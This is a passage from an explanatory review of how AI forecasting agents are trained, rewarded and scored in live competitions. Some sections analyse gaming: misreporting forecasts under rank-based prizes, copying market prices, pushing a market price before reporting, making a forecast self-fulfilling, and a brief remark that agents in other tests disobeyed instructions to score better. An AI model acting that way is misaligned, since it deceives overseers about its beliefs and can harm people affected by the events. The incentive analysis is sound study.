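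The thesis also describes training models on the outcomes of real questions, with a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. In other experiments the division caused the opposite problem, overconfidence, so noise may be the better explanation here.

Market prices are a less noisy target. The main experiment in the thesis used 512 heavily traded questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and based the reward on how close a forecast came to the current price. Measured against these prices, the smallest model's log score improved from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a model trained this way learns to imitate the market, so the result doesn't show how well it predicts events.

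More questions can also average out the noise. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports training on the outcomes of about 100,000 questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. An ensemble of seven trained models reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than much larger models. In simulated bets on Polymarket, the ensemble made a $52 profit, a 10% return. These results don't show whether training increased the models' effort.

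Some of the noise comes from the training method rather than from the outcomes. A model that outputs a probability without writing any reasoning doesn't need to sample several responses and compare them. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train such a model by minimizing the scoring rule directly. They explain that this has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the variance from sampling. An agent that reasons or searches first still needs reinforcement learning, because its score also depends on the steps it chose.

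### Training an agent that searches

Most of the models above read material that someone else had selected. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that training on such material does not teach the agent to search for itself. Ye and colleagues included search in the training. Their agent, based on the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, can search an archive of news articles from before the forecast date, read them and run calculations before it gives its probabilities. The reward was the negative Brier score, with small penalties for invalid formats.

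They trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, most of which the agent forecast on several dates, and tested on 230 later events. The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome the agent rated most likely occurred in 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%. These Brier scores are not comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues, because many questions had more than two possible outcomes and the score adds up the errors over all of them.

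The researchers then separated the effect of finding better evidence from the effect of using evidence better. They saved the articles the agent found before training and those it found after, and had several models forecast from each set without tools. The table gives the resulting Brier scores.

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
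| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

All four forecasters scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training, so the training improved the search in a way that also helped other models. The trained model with the new articles scored 0.074 better than the untrained model with the old ones, but most of that gain, 0.060, came from turning the same articles into better probabilities.

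Even that 0.060 improvement doesn't all come from better reading of the articles. The trained model was already 0.035 better without them, so it had also learned better default probabilities. Turtel and colleagues similarly found that lower bias accounted for most of their improvement.

This experiment comes closer than the others to separating an agent's research from its reporting. But it measures how useful the evidence was, not how much work the agent did to find it. Better articles could come from more searches or from better-chosen ones.

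Models may search less after training in which the reward doesn't depend on search. As a comparison, the researchers also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster, a 2025 method that uses a fixed selection of articles. When this model later had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score on the Polymarket events was 0.765, worse than before training, but its score improved on a second set of questions.

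The payoff can also fail to reward useful work. In one version, the agent could keep a notebook and reread it when forecasting the same event on a later date. The notebook brought no improvement. The Brier score was 0.630 with it and 0.626 without it. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be because the reward scored each date separately, so the agent got no credit for notes that helped later.

### Rewarding the research process

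Outcomes may take months to arrive, and a careless forecast can turn out right. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, therefore rewarded the quality of the research instead. The model GLM-5.2, which was not given the outcome, graded each stretch of research on how well the agent searched, weighed its evidence, drew inferences, justified its probabilities and kept track of earlier findings. Each of these five areas had three criteria, each scored from 0 to 2. The reward was the average score, scaled to between 0 and 1, or −1 if the agent made a serious error such as inventing a fact.

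The researchers examined 150 research runs on 30 live questions and found that runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They argue that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning. But the errors could also have had little effect on the forecasts, in which case rewarding their absence would not improve accuracy.

Their agent, built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, also had a tool for condensing its findings into a short summary and continuing from there. It learned to use this tool from examples before the rubric training. They then tried two training algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO, which uses a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of GRPO's group average.

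| Version | Brier score, 229 ForecastBench questions | Brier score, 126 Polymarket questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no summary tool | 0.198 | 0.221 | – |
| Untrained, with summary tool | – | 0.193 | – |
| Trained on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 | 41,400 |
| Rubric reward, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 47,100 |
| Rubric reward, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 51,500 |

On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came from the summary tool and the examples, which were introduced before the rubric reward. PPO with the rubric reward then lowered the score by another 0.015, and GRPO by only 0.002. With 126 questions from a single week, differences of this size could be due to chance. PPO's improvement on ForecastBench was larger, at 0.041.

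The rubric reward did not always help. When the researchers applied it to the agent without the summary tool, PPO worsened the Brier score on the Polymarket questions from 0.221 to about 0.238, while GRPO improved it to about 0.162. In this version, the judge graded the whole run once instead of grading each stretch of research, which may have made it harder for the agent to learn which steps were good.

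This study measured effort as well as accuracy. On a third set of questions, FutureX, the agent used 14% more tokens after training with PPO and 24% more with GRPO. Most of the extra tokens were reasoning. The agent condensed its findings more often but made fewer tool calls in between, so the total number of calls probably changed little. On one FutureX measure, which gives partial credit for answers with several parts, the extra reasoning did not improve the score with PPO (67.9 before training and 67.7 after) but clearly improved it with GRPO (73.5 after).

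The judging model may also favor longer responses. The rubric calls for thorough searches and well-supported probabilities, and an agent can satisfy it partly by writing more. The reward also lacks the guarantee of a proper scoring rule. Because the judge is not given the outcome, it can favor a forecast of 0.6 over one of 0.7 only if the reasoning seems to support 0.6 better.

Chai and colleagues prove that rubric grades can train an agent in the same direction as outcomes, with less noise, if the grades match the agent's expected final reward. They did not show that GLM-5.2's grades meet this condition. None of the versions they compared learned from outcomes, so the results can't show which kind of reward works better. Testing that would require training the same model on the same questions, separately with each reward, and counting tokens and searches in both cases.

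## Live forecasting competitions and benchmarks

In a live competition, AI agents forecast future events, and the organizer scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The money or reputation usually goes to the developer who built the agent. The developer chooses the model, writes the prompt, pays for searches and decides how long to keep improving the agent, so a prize can lead to better forecasts even if the model is never told about it.

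### How three contests keep score

Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, which picks 20 new events a day from the prediction market Kalshi. People there trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Every model gets the same news articles and current prices, and answers with probabilities.

Besides the Brier score, Yang and colleagues calculate a simulated return. They spend an imaginary dollar on each market, buying the Yes contract if the model's probability is above the price and the No contract otherwise, and average the payouts.

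| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 |

These results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. Newer models have since overtaken all five. GPT-5's lead over the market price is smaller than the margin of error, and every forecaster in the table lost money.

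*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest that rewards agents only for forecasting better than the market. Each round has about seven questions from Polymarket. Agents first record their forecasts in coded form on a public blockchain and reveal them after the deadline, so nobody can copy a rival. The score is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's. If the price is 60 cents, the agent forecasts 0.80 and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Because the agent can't change the market's Brier score, its best strategy is still to report its honest forecast.

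The leaderboard lists names such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but these are placeholders and the scores are simulated. The calculation of how many forecasts a contest needs is more informative. If an agent typically differs from the market price by 15 percentage points, reliably detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. In the simulation, three agents with a real but smaller edge were statistically indistinguishable from the market after 350 forecasts.

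The forecasting platform Metaculus holds a tournament for AI agents, which it calls bots, three times a year, with a prize pool of $50,000 each time. The score compares a bot with its competitors. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If three bots give an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and it happens, their Peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33, which add up to zero.

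If $T_i$ is the sum of a bot's Peer scores over the tournament, its share of the prize pool is

$$\frac{\max(T_i,0)^2}{\sum_j \max(T_j,0)^2}.$$

Sylvain, writing for Metaculus in *New Tournament Scoring*, explains that prizes are based on the square of a forecaster's total score because prizes proportional to the total itself would have been almost the same for everyone. The previous formula gave the best forecaster an average of 41% of the pool in past tournaments, and Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* mentions cases above 90%. The squared formula would have given the best forecaster an average of 21%.

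### Recent results and who gets the prize

In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The combined forecasts of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against the combined human forecasts (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero would mean equal performance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

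Newer models may have narrowed the gap further. On a separate leaderboard in Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, Claude Opus 5 scores 15.9 and Claude Fable 5 scores 15.6, compared with 11.5 for GPT-5.1, the model used by Metaculus's best spring bot.

Only outside developers could win prizes. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and web searches in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, according to its developer. Metaculus repeats this description but does not claim that these methods explain the win.

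A developer could tell the bot about the prize, but Metaculus doesn't do this with its own bots. Its prompt for yes-or-no questions tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and doesn't mention a scoring rule or money. Metaculus also gives outside developers model and search credits, donated by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the news service AskNews, which cover part of their costs. In terms of the theory of effort, the credits make research cheaper while the prize makes it more valuable.

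### When only the winner gets paid

Awarding prizes by rank can reward bots for misreporting their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose eleven bots all believe that an event is 60% likely, and one prize goes to the best Brier score. If all report 0.60, they tie, and each expects about 9% of the prize. If one reports 0.61 while the others report 0.60, it has the best score whenever the event happens, so it wins the whole prize 60% of the time. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

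The other ten bots have the same reason to exaggerate. A bot that reports 0.62 beats the one at 0.61 if the event happens, and the bot with the lowest report wins if it doesn't, so the bots have no reason to stop short of 0 or 1. If seven report 1 and four report 0, although all eleven believe the probability is 0.60, each of the seven expects 8.6% of the prize and each of the four expects 10%. None could do better by changing its report.

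In a post on incentives in forecasting tournaments, Sempere and a co-author point out that prizes for the top few places distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. But luck matters even with hundreds of questions. GreeneiBot2's total of 5,442 points had a margin of error of about 1,070, and the runner-up was only 149 points behind. If the winner took the whole prize, a developer slightly behind the leaders might benefit from gambling on more extreme forecasts. But the squared formula gives first place only 6% more than second, and about twice as much as tenth.

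Squaring still rewards a little risk, because a gain in points raises the prize by more than an equal loss lowers it. Suppose a bot believes an event is 60% likely and everyone else says 50%. Its expected prize is highest when it reports about 65% if it expects 300 points from its other questions, or about 60.2% if it expects 5,000. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, which seems fair for bots at the top of the spring leaderboard.

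Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, remove the distortion by drawing the winner in a lottery. For a single event and $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+S_i-\bar S_{-i}\right),$$

where $S_i$ is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score, and $\bar S_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. A bot can't change the others' scores, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score, which means reporting honestly. Risk aversion doesn't distort the reports either, as with other payments in chances of winning a prize.

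The drawback is that skill only slightly raises a bot's chance of winning. A bot that always knew the outcome would win 11.3% of the time against ten bots that reported 0.60, and each of those would win 8.9% of the time. With many events, the organizer can hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters still have an incentive to report honestly if they believe the events are independent. But even the all-knowing bot would need about 1,400 such events before its expected lead over any one rival was twice the lead's standard deviation.

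Instead of holding a lottery, an organizer could split the money according to the same formula. This would remove the luck, and honest forecasting would still be the best strategy for anyone indifferent to risk, but the all-knowing bot would get only 11.3% of the money. Metaculus rejected proportional prizes for a similar reason.

### Accurate forecasts and profitable bets

Some contests reward profit instead of accuracy, and the two can rank forecasters differently. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.6 and a Yes contract costs 50 cents. Forecaster A predicts 0.45 and forecaster B predicts 0.90. A is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 versus 0.33.

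But A thinks Yes is overpriced, so it spends its dollar on two No contracts. These pay $2 with probability 0.4, or 80 cents on average. B spends its dollar on two Yes contracts, which pay $1.20 on average. B makes money despite its exaggerated forecast because it is right that Yes is underpriced.

Like the threshold payment in the theory of effort, this betting rule pays the same for a forecast of 0.51 as for one of 0.99, but its kink is at the market price.

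The size of the bets can reverse the result. Suppose each forecaster divides the dollar between Yes and No in proportion to its own probabilities. Yang and colleagues show that this is the best strategy for a bettor with logarithmic utility. A puts 45 cents on Yes and 55 cents on No, and gets back 90 cents or $1.10. B puts 90 cents on Yes and 10 cents on No, and gets back $1.80 or 20 cents. If both repeated these bets many times and reinvested their winnings, A's money would shrink by about 2.5% per round and B's by about 25%. The average logarithm of the return on such bets equals the forecaster's log score minus the market's, so ranking forecasters by this average gives the same order as ranking them by log score.

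In Prophet Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 had a worse Brier score than Grok-4 but a higher return, though the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Such a large difference between platforms makes it hard to treat profit as a measure of forecasting ability. Xu and colleagues cite the M6 forecasting competition as another case where predictive skill and profitable decisions differed.

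### Scoring well without forecasting better

If contestants choose their own questions and the organizer averages Brier scores, the easiest way to get a lower (better) score is to choose easy questions. A calibrated bot that answers only when it is 95% sure has an expected score of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for an equally well-informed bot that answers only 50-50 questions.

Peer scores solve this problem because they compare forecasters with each other, and everyone does well on an easy question. Sylvain gives the example of asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Five such questions would add about 500 points to everyone's total if Metaculus compared forecasts with a fixed 50% guess, but they add nothing to a total of Peer scores.

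Ranking by the sum of Peer scores rewards answering many questions. This protects the tournament from bots that get lucky on a few questions, but it favours contestants that don't tire, such as bots. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest mainly for people, one of Metaculus's bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 humans. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* adds that the bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. It therefore finished ahead of almost everyone who answered few questions, but behind most of those who answered nearly all of them.

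Copying other forecasts is another shortcut. A model that repeated the market price in Prophet Arena would have had a better Brier score than four of the five models in the table. Yang and colleagues put the prices in the prompt, and in a test on 100 events, models that saw only the prices did almost as well on average as those that also read the news. In Foresight Arena, a copier scores exactly zero. In many tournaments, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for part of the time a question is open, and in spring 2026 it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A bot could still look up a similar question on a prediction market.

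A developer can also enter many bots and advertise the luckiest. If an unskilled bot has a 5% chance of passing a test of skill, 20 independent unskilled bots have a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. Metaculus therefore allows only one prize-eligible bot per user, bans human involvement in the forecasts and reserves the right to inspect the code. Foresight Arena is open to any blockchain address, which makes such a limit hard to enforce.

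### Answers that leak into back-tests

In a back-test, a model forecasts events that have already happened. Developers like back-tests because they can score the forecasts immediately, but information about the outcomes may leak to the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, where the material given to the model contains information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, where the model's training data included the outcome.

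Yang and colleagues tested models' memory of 100 Kalshi events from before each model's training data ended. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event that it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recall events in every category, but were wrong about almost all of those in politics and weather. In a back-test on such events, memory would help some models and mislead others, which could change their ranking as well as raise their scores.

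The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Metaculus, in explaining its scoring, uses the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve yes at any time before 2030 but can't resolve no until then. A back-test assembled in 2026 from settled questions would therefore include it only if the answer was yes. A model that learned this pattern could forecast 100% without any information about space travel.

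Live scoring can create a similar loophole when forecasts earn points for every day they stand. At first, only a yes can settle the question, so a forecaster could say nearly 100% and lower the number later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging daily scores through the planned closing date and counting the days after an early answer as zero.

A live question protects against leaked outcomes because nobody knows the outcome yet. Some agents may still have more recent news than others, so Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts made within three hours of the result. Organizers also need to limit what agents can access, since AI agents in other kinds of tests have sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to get a better score.

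### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can also score well by making its forecast come true. The bubbles among forecasters paid according to their error are one example, but a single forecaster can do this too. Suppose a newspaper publishes a bot's forecast that a bank will fail with probability $q$, and some customers withdraw their money because of it. The actual probability of failure then becomes $0.3+0.5q$.

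The only accurate report is 0.6, because it makes the probability of failure 0.6 as well. But the expected Brier score works out to

$$0.3-0.1q,$$

which is lowest, and therefore best, for a report of 1. The bank then fails with probability 0.8, and the bot's expected score is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate report. The bot has overstated the risk and also raised it by 20 percentage points. Under the log score, it would do best to report about 0.82, which makes the true probability 0.71.

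Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* that proper scoring rules in general reward forecasters who can influence an outcome for making it more predictable, because forecasters can expect better scores on predictable events. They also prove that when there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can find a rule that makes the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to accurate. This is impossible in general with more than two outcomes.

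The curve $u(q)$ of an honest agent's expected earnings explains how the repair works. If $f(q)$ is the probability of the event after a report of $q$, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$q-f(q)=f'(q)\,\frac{u'(q)}{u''(q)}.$$

The right-hand side is small if the curve bends sharply relative to its slope. For example, with $u(q)=e^{10q}$, the best report in the bank example is 0.70 when the true probability is 0.65, which reduces the gap to 0.05. But this curve bends about 3,000 times less at 0.1 than at 0.9, so the rule gives almost no reward for accuracy about unlikely events. Keeping the forecast secret until the outcome is known is simpler, but then nobody can use it in time.

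Metaculus asked whether one of its bots would rank in the top 100 of a tournament in early 2025. The bots gave this an 81% chance and the professionals 0.7%, and it happened. A bot in that tournament could have made the event more likely by forecasting well on other questions, though there is no sign that any bot did so for this reason. A bot can't influence the outcomes of most tournament questions, such as those about Tesla's deliveries.

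An agent could also influence the benchmark instead of the event. Suppose an agent in Foresight Arena agrees with a market price of 60 cents, but buys enough contracts to push it to 70 just before the deadline. If it then reports 0.60, it expects a scoring edge of 0.01 over the price it distorted. The organizers choose heavily traded markets to reduce noise in the price, which also makes this manipulation more expensive.

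### The payoff and everything else

Metaculus raised its prizes while the bots were improving. In *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, Metaculus promised $30,000 for each of four quarterly contests, the last in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the pool was $50,000 and the bots had almost caught up with the professionals. This improvement can't be attributed to the larger prize, because developers also had better models, longer tournaments and more published code to learn from.

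There is better evidence that developers' work makes a difference. Metaculus enters its own bots, which call a model with one simple prompt and a news summary. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 in the autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. A growing number of outside developers now do better than a simple prompt. But the 18th-placed bot, which could not win a prize, still finished ahead of 94 of the 111 outside bots, though some of those 94 may have missed many questions.

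*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a proof by Ao and colleagues that if two systems differ both in how they work and in the information they can get, the gap in their results can't be attributed to either difference alone. This applies to live forecasting competitions, where payoffs add a further difference. A developer may buy better searches to win the prize, or simply because they have a large budget.

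Nechepurenko and Shuvalov kept the model, prompt template and tools the same and varied only how several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together. On 100 questions, no two of the five arrangements differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A contest that changed only the payoff could easily need more than 100 questions to show a difference.

Some of Metaculus's own bots use the same model with different reasoning settings, which allows a rough test of effort. The spring scores in the table are averages against Metaculus's other bots, and the leaderboard uses a different scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

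| Model | Standard or lower setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, spring tournament | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, spring tournament | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5, leaderboard | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.5, leaderboard | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaderboard | 10.5 | 11.8 |

The high setting scored better in three pairs and made almost no difference in the other two. The 95% intervals overlap for the two spring pairs. A developer who spent more on reasoning to try to win a prize might therefore have gained a few points or nothing, depending on the model.
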